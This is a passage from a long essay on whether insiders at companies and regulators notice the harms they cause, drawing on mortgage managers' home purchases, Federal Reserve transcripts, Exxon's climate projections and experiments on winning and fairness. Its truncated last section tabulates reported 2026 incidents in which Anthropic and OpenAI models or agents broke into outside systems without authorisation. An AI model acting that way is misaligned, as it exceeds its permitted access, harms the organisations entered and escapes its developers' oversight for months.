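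People who stayed have had some effect. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Top researchers are hard to replace, so executives have to take their views seriously. But it is difficult to say how much the researchers achieved, because the companies were also facing a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, and OpenAI says that what it observes in its own technology drives its positions. The same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin identifies them as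 safety researchers and argues that the reasons they say they were given are weak.

Robinson concluded that he could not do enough from inside OpenAI. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he says he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that events moved so fast that this was nearly impossible. He doubts that humility comes naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He wants the industry to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, who would bring technical skill from outside the AI business.

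Wiblin thinks AI companies need both staff who object loudly and staff who sometimes quit and speak in public. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity where he works, gives similarly mixed advice. It calls such a job an important option for someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that some roles could do substantial harm.

Much depends on what a particular person could see or say after leaving. Zarkesh understood Anthropic's distrust of its rivals better once he was meeting people elsewhere, which required no confidential data. But a researcher who reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour would lose access to them on leaving. What former employees know also goes out of date, probably within months at the current pace. Benton has tried to avoid this by moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the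 risks of AI companies' systems, where he can keep examining them.

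## What bankers, central bankers and oil companies knew

Bengio, Coxon and Prince have each described what they used to know or believe, and each had reasons to describe it in a particular way. Researchers have also found evidence that depends less on such accounts. They have examined what Wall Street's mortgage managers did with their own money, what America's central bankers said in confidential meetings, and what the oil company Exxon's own scientists calculated before the harm occurred.

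### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

American house prices roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. Banks had fed the boom through securitisation, which means buying thousands of mortgages, bundling them and selling investors shares in the payments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later wrote that "alarm bells were clanging" inside financial institutions before the crash. If the people who traded the bundles had noticed the warnings, they would probably have protected themselves.

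In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used the homes that mortgage traders bought and sold to test whether they expected a crash. A home is usually a large part of its owner's wealth, so he has good reason to think hard before buying one. A trader who expects a crash may keep trading mortgages because his bonus depends on it, but his bonus doesn't depend on buying a home. Shares in his employer would be weaker evidence of what he expected, because people also hold those out of loyalty.

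The researchers selected 400 managers who worked on mortgages from the 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in January 2006. They deliberately included many from firms that later got into trouble, such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and the insurer AIG. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors, below the top executives but closer to the loans. The researchers used public records to trace these managers' home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

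They did the same for two comparison groups of 400. The first was equity analysts who studied large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more in the boom, but had no inside knowledge of mortgages. The second was lawyers outside property law, who were similar to the managers in age and location and represented well-off people in general.

Someone who was sure a crash was coming would have sold a home or moved somewhere cheaper between 2004 and 2006. But moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time, so the researchers added a weaker test. Someone who was merely worried would at least have avoided buying a second home or trading up to a more expensive one. (They left first homes out of this test, since people often buy those because of their age or family rather than the state of the market.) For every 100 homeowners in each group, the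 numbers of transactions were:

| | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
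| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers failed both tests. They sold no faster than the analysts, and in 2005, near the peak, they bought considerably more. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts that year was 6.8 purchases per 100 owners. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could be chance. The difference amounts to at most two dozen extra homes, so its direction matters more than its exact size. In 2004 and 2005, the gap with the analysts was also wider in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger, than around New York, but the Californian comparison covers only 52 people.

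Cheng and his co-authors also tested whether the managers had bought homes as prices rose and sold just before they fell. They compared each person's actual returns with what he would have earned by keeping the homes he owned in 2000 and not trading. Trading reduced returns for all three groups, by 3.8 percentage points over the decade for the managers and by 2.0 for the others. With the usual adjustments, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, while the difference from the lawyers could again be chance.

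Managers who sold mortgage securities for issuers did 6 points worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities as investors. This counts against the view that the sellers knew the securities were bad. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did badly with their homes. That fits Bénabou's model, in which denial spreads among people whose fortunes are tied together, though some of them may have lost their jobs and had to sell their homes.

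The managers may also have bought more because they had more to spend. The average income they reported when buying a home was 37% higher in the boom than in the years before it, while the analysts' was 16% higher. But a manager who knew that the good years were about to end should still have bought a cheaper home relative to his income. Instead, the managers' average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, and the analysts' from 2.9 to 3.1, so the managers were no more careful than the analysts. These figures come from mortgage applications and are noisy. The managers' second homes were more often flats than the analysts' were, and no further away, which suggests that the managers meant to let some of them for profit.

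Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who were certain of a crash bought houses too. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another famous pessimist, bought an apartment on Park Avenue for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman collapsed. He never lived in it and sold it for just over $5 million.

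Buying a house doesn't prove that someone is optimistic about house prices, but this objection is weaker against the comparison between groups. Losing a townhouse would have made little difference to Paulson's finances, but a manager earning $350,000 a year would have felt the loss. A taste for big houses also doesn't explain why mortgage managers bought more of them than equity analysts at similar firms. Faster-growing incomes might explain some of the difference, and the income data are too poor to rule that out.

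Cheng and colleagues list other limits. They could not see people's other investments, so a manager might have protected himself elsewhere, though betting against house prices was difficult at the time. They also concede that someone who weighed all the managers' information perfectly might still have missed the bubble. Finally, they tested only whether the managers were fully aware that a crash was coming, and a manager who saw a one-in-five chance of a crash might still have bought a beach house.

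Lawsuits have brought up emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage, which seems to conflict with the house purchases. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests that bankers may have known about the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and still failed to foresee the collapse of the wider market. A trader could know that many borrowers in a bundle would never repay, and so that somebody would lose money, while believing that house prices could not fall all over the country at once. Prominent traders reportedly did believe this. As late as August 2007, Joseph Cassano, of AIG's financial products business, told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on such securities. If Cheng is right, these people had noticed the bad loans but not the systemic harm the loans would do together. They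 may still have known that they were hurting particular borrowers and investors, which the study did not test.

### What central bankers said behind closed doors

The Federal Reserve oversaw the competition among banks and had a duty to watch for trouble. It earned no fees from mortgages, and it had more data than any bank and a large staff of economists. If it also missed the danger, bonuses cannot fully explain why people miss such dangers.

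The Federal Reserve publishes word-for-word transcripts of its interest-rate committee's private meetings about five years after they take place. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used these transcripts to work out why the committee was so slow to recognise the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier version of the work, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes running the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 through a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each stretch of talk belongs to each set. Nobody defines the sets beforehand, so a researcher has to decide what each one is about. A set containing "foreclosure", "lender" and "subprime", for example, would probably be about risky mortgages. The three sociologists also read the transcripts closely to check whether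 they supported the model's results.

The study found that the language of macroeconomics, which studies output, jobs and inflation across a whole economy, dominated the meetings throughout. The committee discussed the housing market, subprime loans and the securities that banks built from them, but as separate subjects. Its members did not work out how families' defaults could make the securities lose value and the banks holding them fail. Even after Lehman collapsed in September 2008, they showed surprisingly little recognition that a meltdown was under way.

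The published version adds that members generally interpreted uncomfortable facts favourably and treated odd ones as marginal or normal, much as NASA's engineers did with burnt O-rings. Fligstein and his co-authors accept that every framework limits what people can understand, but they blame this one because macroeconomists of the time had detailed theories of how interest rates affect spending and little to say about how one bank's losses spread to another.

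On this account, the committee failed to see the crisis because it thought like economists, not because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve or think like the industry it oversees. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis*, a summary of the earlier version, says that a profession's power depends on limiting who gets to speak in an organisation and in what terms. Someone who had watched foreclosures spread along a street in Cleveland would have had to turn what they saw into a forecast of consumer spending before it counted as relevant. Burke would have recognised this as trained incapacity, which can occur without anyone gaining from the error.

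Some economists on the committee saw the danger anyway. In *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, published by Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong counts five people who seemed to him to broadly understand the situation. They included William Dudley, who briefed the committee on markets, and Janet Yellen, then head of the San Francisco Fed. Yellen is a macroeconomist, so the framework may have made the danger harder to see, but not impossible. There was also much more evidence of it by 2008 than in 2005.

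Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, examined a wider range of Fed documents and put more emphasis on what officials attended to. They found that policymakers and staff knew about the relevant developments in financial markets but seldom focused on them. In a summary on VoxEU, they report that very few of the 1,000 to 1,500 documents the Fed published each year discussed risks to the financial system as a whole. In 1998 the near-collapse of one hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, alarmed the Fed enough for it to broker a rescue, but over the following decade only 12 of 14,253 documents mentioned the fund. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, raised some of the growing problems in a 2005 speech, but the concern did not last.

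The two explanations fit together fairly well, because people don't spend much time on facts that have no place in their picture of how things work. Mark Roe raises a more basic objection in Project Syndicate's *The Regulatory Confidence Cycle*. He argues that underestimating financial risk is the norm, and that criticism of the Fed misses this. If people with quite different training also missed the crisis, macroeconomics can't be the main reason the Fed missed it. The sociologists would have needed a comparison group to answer him, such as the minutes of a regulator run by lawyers or accountants.

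Transcripts are also imperfect evidence of what committee members believed. Members know that the public will eventually read them, and a central banker who expects a panic has reasons to choose his words carefully even among colleagues. A topic model is built to separate subjects, so the finding that the subjects stayed apart may be partly a result of the method. The argument therefore depends mostly on the close reading, and readers who know what happened next will see connections that were much less obvious at the time.

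### What Exxon's scientists calculated

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, privately briefed the company's management committee on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. One of his graphs showed the gas making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then set up a serious climate research programme. One advantage of a company's internal forecasts over bankers' homes and central bankers' transcripts as evidence is that anyone can later check the forecasts against what happened.

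*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's projections of future temperature with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. It examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by staff of Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, formed by a merger in 1999. Twelve of these documents and papers contained projections, 16 in all, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

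The simpler of its two tests compares projected and observed warming per decade. That can be unfair to a forecaster who understood the climate but guessed wrongly how much fuel people would burn. The other test therefore asks how much warming a projection implies for a given amount of extra carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the extra heating in watts per square metre is roughly

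ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

so a doubling adds about 3.7. Dividing the projected warming by ΔF and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming that the projection implies for a doubling. The study does the same with observed warming and heating. On either test, a projection counts as accurate if its difference from the observed figure is within the 95% margin of error.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the simpler test and 12 passed the other test. Some graphs contained several projections, for high and low emissions. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of the 12 passed the simpler test and 9 passed the other. The share that proved accurate is between 63% and 83%, depending on the test and the way of counting.

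These percentages favor vague forecasts, because wide error bars make a projection more likely to pass. Both of the graphs that failed the simpler test had no error bars. The averages are more convincing. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 projections from universities and governments averaged 0.19°C. The study also gives each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72% on warming over time, compared with 69% for the outside projections. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented in his famous 1988 testimony to Congress scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's staff also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. The UN's panel of climate scientists announced in 1995 that it had been detected.

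In public Exxon sounded much less sure. A 1988 internal memo had advised it to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C. By the formula above, that is about 3.1°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, close to climate scientists' current best estimate of 3°C for the eventual warming.

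Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler told reporters that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. According to Scientific American, he said that Exxon's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. This is a fair answer to the charge that Exxon kept its climate science secret, since several of the projections appeared in published papers. But if its scientists kept up with everyone else's, the company had access to what everyone else knew, which is what the study claims. The answer also does not explain the chief executives' statements. *ExxonMobil scientists accurately predicted catastrophic fossil fuel-driven global warming*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, calls the company's response more disinformation.

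The researchers are not neutral either. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies, testified to legislators and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. The grant record for Supran and colleagues lists the Rockefeller Family Fund. That is a reason to check their arithmetic, which others can do because the documents are public.

It is harder to say what Raymond and Tillerson believed. The files show that Exxon had noticed the danger and measured it rather well. The company circulated the 1982 projection widely among its managers, so the warning reached people with power, unlike the engineers' objections on the night before Challenger's launch. But a chief executive can receive a forecast without believing it, particularly one that threatens his business, and the files do not show whether Raymond was deceiving the public or had convinced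 himself that what he said was true.

### Why the oil company knew more than the bankers

Having a lot to lose was clearly not enough to make people see a danger. The mortgage managers bought second homes, and within two or three years the crash hit their homes and their jobs. Exxon's executives had less at stake, since in 1982 they could expect to retire before anyone even detected the warming, and most of the damage would fall on strangers. Yet the company's scientists predicted the warming correctly. If dread makes people look away, personal exposure may even have made the managers less likely to see the danger.

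Exxon paid people to estimate how much the climate would warm. In a sense the banks paid for similar work, because the managers' job included judging how likely many mortgages were to default together. But the banks made money when deals went through, whereas a climate modeller at Exxon could report 3°C or 1°C of warming without losing the company a sale that quarter. The Fed was responsible for watching for such risks and had economists who could study them, but they wrote about other things. Perhaps the harm is more likely to be seen when someone is employed to measure it and is paid the same whatever the result.

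The speed of a harm affects both how easy it is to foresee and how easy it is to put off. Warming is gradual and follows physics that doesn't depend on what people think, so Exxon's scientists could refine their models for decades. A housing crash depends partly on when buyers lose confidence. Few people got rich by predicting that in 2007, which suggests it was hard to predict, and this may be the main reason the managers failed. But a gradual harm is also easier to leave to one's successors. Exxon had plenty of time to act on its forecasts and spent much of it disputing them in public.

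Exxon also does not fit the view that insiders see the harm but cannot stop causing it on their own. Unlike the informed firm in the two-firm race, it had little to gain from a rule that applied to everybody. A limit on carbon would have reduced Exxon's sales and spared it little of the damage, so it could understand the science completely and still oppose the rule. A company's statements about regulation are therefore a poor guide to what it knows when the harm falls mainly on others.

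The three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Part of the contrast between the oil company and the bankers could also come from where the researchers looked, since one study examined the private lives of ordinary managers, another the discussions of a committee, and the third the calculations of specialists. Exxon's marketing staff might have looked as unconcerned as the bankers if someone had tracked whether they bought houses on low-lying beaches in the 1980s. Some bank's files may likewise contain a risk analyst's memo that predicted the whole crash.

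A great strength of both the home study and the Exxon study is that they compare insiders with outsiders who faced the same question at the same time. Exxon's scientists predicted warming about as well as academic ones, and the mortgage managers were no better than lawyers at foreseeing the crash. This weakens the claim that insiders see harm best, though perhaps only for harms that show up in public data, such as air temperatures and house prices. A company's advantage should be larger when the only signs of harm are in its own records.

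### Which cases come to light

Lawyers who sue a company search its files for proof that it knew, because knowledge can make it liable. Fortune (2023) reports that by the time the Exxon study appeared, state attorneys general and members of Congress had opened investigations or filed lawsuits accusing Exxon and other fuel companies of misleading investors and the public. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor, called the new analysis "a stick of dynamite". Journalists also have much more of a story when a company knew than when nobody there had thought about the matter. Supran and his co-authors list many others whose documents show early knowledge of warming, including the coal industry, General Motors, Ford, Total and Shell, but there is no similar list of companies that didn't know.

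Famous cases can badly exaggerate how often companies know about the harm they cause, because revealing documents may be more likely to surface from the companies that knew. Suppose that 100 companies have each done serious harm and that 20 of them knew. Lawyers and journalists get revealing documents from half of those 20, but from only one in 20 of the others. The public then hears about 10 companies that knew and 4 that did not, so about 70% of the companies in the public cases knew, compared with 20% of all 100.

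Of the three studies, the one by Cheng and colleagues suffers least from this, because they took their names from a conference list that predated the crash and looked up everyone's homes in the same way, regardless of what each person turned out to have known. The Fed releases its transcripts whether or not they are embarrassing, although scholars would have had less reason to study them if the Fed had seen the crisis coming. Supran and colleagues chose Exxon, which was already notorious, because, they explain, it had left the largest public collection of such projections and had actively attacked climate science. Their study is excellent evidence that a successful company can understand a systemic harm while denying it in public, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this happens.

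There is also an opposite bias, which is harder to measure. A company that understands its legal position can discuss a danger by telephone or avoid commissioning research on it, and employees who have read about emails being used in court will write fewer of their own. A lack of incriminating documents is therefore weak evidence that a company didn't know about the harm. To find out how common such knowledge is, researchers would have to list harmful industries without regard to what their files contain, then search all the files equally hard.

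## Experiments on whether winning changes judgement

The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 had chosen finance, and their firms had chosen them, so comparing their purchases with the lawyers' can't show whether success made people optimistic or optimistic people were more likely to succeed. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by letting chance decide who wins. If the judgements of winners and losers then differ by more than chance would explain, winning is the cause.

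### A rigged card game

Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019), in *It's not just how the game is played*, used a card game that takes almost no skill. In the Swap Game, two players get nine cards each, and the first to get rid of them all wins the round. The player who wins the most of seven rounds wins the game. Between rounds, the players swap one or two cards. In one version, the winner of the previous round trades their weakest cards for the loser's strongest, so an early lead tends to grow. In another, the winner trades their strongest cards for the loser's weakest. In a third, the players swap cards at random. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to the versions. Everyone got $2.50, and the winner of each game got another $5.

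Afterwards the players said whether the outcome was fair and whether it had depended mostly on luck, skill or the rules. *Winners overlook rigged games' lack of fairness, study finds* (Associated Press, 2019) reports Molina as saying that 60% of winners called the game fair, compared with 30% of losers. Winners also attributed the result to talent three times as often as losers did.

The gap narrowed as the card swaps did more to decide the result and the bias became blatant. Both groups became less likely to call the game fair, and this drop was faster among winners. The researchers named this effect after Warren Buffett, the billionaire who has called for higher taxes on the rich. Winners were still more likely than losers to call the game fair when the rules favoured them most heavily.

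In TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played*, Bucca and Molina report that the gap between winners' and losers' views of the game's fairness was widest when players swapped cards at random. That complicates the usual reading of the experiment, because random swaps gave nobody a built-in advantage. The winners who called the game fair were arguably right, and some of the losers were making excuses, though others may have thought that luck shouldn't decide who gets $5. So the experiment is evidence that losing distorts judgement as well as winning, which is a reason not to treat the losers' opinion as the accurate one.

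A gap like this could also arise without anyone believing what suits them. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the better player always wins and that the game is pure luck, and she is 70% sure that she is the better player. By Bayes' rule, a win should raise her belief that the game rewards skill from 50% to 58%, and a loss should lower it to 38%. Her only mistake is her initial overconfidence, which winning leaves uncorrected, much as a run of safe launches left mistaken beliefs uncorrected at NASA.

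### Winning by guessing a bead

Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, used a completely random procedure that looked slightly merit-based. In their dictator game, one person, the dictator, divided €5 with a stranger who had no say. In the plain version, a computer chose the dictator. In the other two, the computer picked one of 19 beads on a necklace and both people guessed which. Whoever guessed better became the dictator in one of these versions and the recipient in the other.

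Guessing a random bead takes no skill, but when the better guess earned the dictator role, dictators gave away an average of €1.31, compared with €1.69 in the plain version. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.7. When the worse guess earned the role, they gave €1.71, practically the same as in the plain version, even though they said the other person deserved the role slightly more.

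The evidence is rather weak. It comes from 129 people at a German university laboratory, and the researchers tested only for a fall in giving when the better guess won. A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also decided how much to give before learning whether they were the dictator. The experiment therefore measured how much people plan to give if they win, and actually winning might affect them more or less.

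### Where the advantaged look

In both experiments, participants judged facts that were in plain view. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2021), in *Fair Shares and Selective Attention*, studied which facts people look at. Their online participants did tasks such as counting the zeros in a table. The researchers then randomly paid half of them three times as much per correct answer as the other half. The next day, 600 of the participants divided the joint earnings of pairs made up of one person on the high rate and one on the low rate.

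Before each decision, participants could move the mouse over hidden boxes to see how much money each person had brought in or how many correct answers each had given. If one person gave 10 correct answers at 30p each and the other gave 20 at 10p each, the first would have brought in £3 and the second £2. The first person would then deserve 60% of the total based on money, but a third based on correct answers.

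People with the high rate spent relatively less time looking at the number of correct answers, and they kept more of the money. When they then divided money between pairs of strangers, with nothing at stake for themselves, they still looked less at the number of correct answers and favoured the stranger with the high rate, though both effects were smaller. The published version, *Fair Shares and Selective Attention* (2024), reports the same pattern.

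This experiment is the most relevant to whether successful people notice a harm, because the advantage affected what they looked at. The bias seems to begin when people have something to gain, as Sinclair described, and to persist after the gain is gone, like the habit of Burke's chickens. A parcel manager who moved to the city's transport department might similarly keep checking delivery times before injuries.

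The effect of having the high rate also seems fairly easy to reduce. In a second experiment, Amasino and colleagues limited how long people could look at each kind of information. Looking at the answers for one second longer, relative to the money, cut the effect by at least a quarter.

### Choosing not to know

People can also choose not to find out whether they are harming someone. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One person chose between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5, but she didn't know which option was better for him. If taking the $6 left him with $1, she would cost him $4 to gain $1. If it left him with $5, the $6 option was better for both of them. She could find out by clicking a button, for free.

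In this experiment, 44% of people chose without clicking, according to *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that reuses the original paper's title. They ran the test double-blind, hiding individual choices from the experimenters too, which makes it less likely that people were reacting to being watched.

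Vu and colleagues later combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in a meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). They found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it automatically. If those who looked behaved as they would have if given the information automatically, this implies that about four in ten of those who didn't look (15.6 out of 40) would have acted generously if told, while the rest would mostly have made the same choice.

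The 40% is an average of very different results. Across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compare, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Small details of the set-up can greatly change the result. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the information unless they refused it. In another, putting the two decisions on separate screens made people much more likely to look, though an earlier comparison had found hardly any difference.

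Some of this ignorance is probably inattention, since people hurry through online tasks. But inattention can't explain all of it, because participants readily click the button when the answer wouldn't oblige them to give anything up. Either way, a sensible precaution for a parcel company is to put the injury figures on every manager's screen instead of in a file that managers can ask for.

Nobody in these experiments had won anything, so the results can't show that winners avoid information more than other people do. They do suggest a reason winners might. Grossman and Hua report that people are less likely to avoid the facts when treating the other person fairly costs them little money, and a market leader usually has more to give up than its competitors.

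### Power and the letter on the forehead

Psychologists have also argued that power makes people worse at seeing someone else's point of view. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked some people to recall a time when they had power over somebody, and others to recall a time when somebody had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

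The finding became popular but has not held up well. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) retested the link between power and perspective-taking with participant pools from many universities. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records this as a failed replication that provided no evidence of an effect.

In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead test in person and online. Only their American online group leaned in the predicted direction. Across all groups, the odds ratio was 0.85 (95% range 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means power makes no difference. This range is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with one as large as the original.

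Lammers, Galinsky and their co-authors suggest that the result depends on how easily people can recall having power. A student who struggles to think of an example may feel less powerful than before. This could be right, but it narrows a general claim about power to a claim about one memory exercise. The failed replications mean that anyone who thinks powerful people are bad at taking other people's perspectives needs other evidence. They don't show that powerful people are good at it, because spending a few minutes remembering power is very different from running a company.

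### Whether winners cheat more

In 2016 Amos Schurr and Ilana Ritov reported that people who had just beaten someone in a contest of skill were more likely to steal money afterwards. Their participants first did a visual task in pairs, and the experimenters told them who had won. Half of them then each rolled two dice under a cup, looked at the result through a hole, and took that many shekels from an envelope of 12. The other half received what was left. An honest group would take 7 on average. The winners took significantly more, but the losers did not. Schurr and Ritov suggested that winning gives people a sense of entitlement.

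Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, found serious faults in Schurr and Ritov's design. Schurr and Ritov compared winners with a control group who had not competed, but they ran that group as a separate study instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 23 people in it rolled the dice. If winners took more than losers, the direct comparison between them could not show whether winning had encouraged cheating or losing had discouraged it.

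Colman and his co-authors ran a larger version and registered their plan in advance, so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. They randomly assigned 259 students to win, lose or do the visual task without competing. They avoided lying about who had won by pairing half of the competitors with an accomplice who deliberately scored zero and the other half with one who scored perfectly. The dice paid 25p a spot, so honest players would take £1.75 on average. The winners took £2.13, the losers £2.04 and the control group £2.03. Each group cheated a little on average, and the differences between the groups were well within what chance could produce.

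A second study, with 275 students online, used ten coin tosses and had much the same result. Winners and losers both claimed 5.7 heads on average. Winners also scored no higher than the other groups on a questionnaire about entitlement, and if anything slightly lower.

The new studies don't rule out a small effect. Based on the published averages and spreads in the first one, the 95% range for the difference runs from winners taking about 12p less than losers to winners taking about 30p more. Colman and colleagues also mention a difference in procedure that might matter. The original participants knew that their leftover money would go to someone who had not played the dice game, and may have felt less bad about taking it. But if the effect appears only under that condition, we can't infer much from it about successful people in general. The original study's control group, with 23 people,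 was too small to settle the matter. The British control group overclaimed by about one spot of the dice, and a group of 23 would reveal cheating on that scale only about half of the time.

### Rich and poor outside the laboratory

If success makes a system look fair, people who do well in a society should also consider it more legitimate than people who do badly do. Much of the survey evidence supports this. Research cited by Amasino and colleagues found that affluent Americans are more likely than average Americans to explain inequality by hard work and intelligence. Across countries, people with higher incomes condemn benefit fraud more strongly and tax evasion less strongly.

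They also offered 767 people in an online survey a choice of two articles, one about how much luck contributes to success and one about why high earners work longer hours. Of those earning over £70,000, 36% chose the article about luck, compared with 56% of those earning under £10,000. The researchers expected this because they thought the article about luck might make high earners doubt that they deserved their incomes. But high earners who work long hours may also just have been more interested in an article about people like themselves.

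Some psychologists have predicted the opposite pattern. According to system justification theory, developed by John Jost and others, people want to believe that the society they depend on is fair. Those at the bottom may want this most, since otherwise they would have to think they suffer for no good reason. Early survey results seemed to support this prediction. In 2013 Mark Brandt tested it on American and international surveys with more than 150,000 respondents. In most cases, people with higher status saw the system as more legitimate, or status made practically no difference. This counts against the theory, but the many results near zero also count against the idea that success reliably makes people think well of the system.

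Being disadvantaged does not reliably make people more sensitive to unfairness either. In three laboratory experiments with 444 people, those who first faced unfavourable conditions later cared less about unfair treatment than those who started with favourable ones, perhaps because they had got used to it.

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of success from the kind of person who succeeds, but studies of people whose fortunes changed by accident sometimes can. Amasino and colleagues cite a 2007 study of people who obtained legal title to their land more or less by accident and later held more pro-market views. Another study found that equality became more morally appealing to people after they became sick or disabled. These changes in fortune were real and lasted far longer than a card game, so they are better evidence than the Swap Game that someone's position changes their opinion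 of the system. However, these people may have changed their minds because their experience taught them something true about markets or luck.

### From minutes of play to a career

The experiments mostly measured opinions about fairness, a few minutes after someone had won a few dollars. That is very different from asking an executive with twenty years in an industry to judge whether it injures people. The wiggle-room experiments involved something closer to harm, since the stranger ended up $4 poorer, but they didn't include competition.

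A longer career could make the bias stronger or weaker. The habit of looking at the convenient figures seems to form within a day, and years of practice might entrench it. But an executive has more chances than a card player to discover a mistake, and has colleagues who may point it out. The mortgage managers had years of experience and chances to discover their mistake, and still bought houses at the top of the market. However, they were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so their example cannot establish that the work caused the bias.

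These experiments also leave out insiders' knowledge. The winner and loser of the Swap Game see the same cards and rules. Outside the laboratory, a somewhat biased parcel manager with braking data may still estimate the injuries better than an impartial neighbour without it. An experiment can measure the bias, but whether that bias outweighs the extra knowledge will differ between industries.

A more useful experiment would have pairs of people compete at a task in which working faster takes money from a bystander. Chance would decide who won, and each player would see some of the losses. Everyone would then estimate the bystanders' total losses, and the researchers would pay half of the players for accuracy. If winners gave lower estimates than losers only when accuracy earned them nothing, they would probably be making excuses. If they still gave lower estimates when an accurate one paid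 more than winning, they would be failing to see the harm. The researchers could also run the contest for several weeks and let the players vote on a speed limit at the end. This would test whether winners who estimated the losses correctly would support the limit.

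## What AI developers have noticed, missed and supported in law

Researchers cannot randomly assign which AI company leads the race. But in 2026 several developers had to say publicly when their mistakes happened and explain them, so outsiders can now compare what the companies did with what they said. An executive can easily warn of catastrophe, but it is harder to search the company's records for trouble or back a law that could halt its work.

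### Who noticed the incidents

From January onwards, AI models took actions on outside systems that nobody had authorised, mostly while their developers were testing them. Five cases have reasonably good dates:

| What happened | When | Who noticed | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | 9 September |
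| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to 3 months or so | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 10 September | Up to 12 weeks | 24 September |
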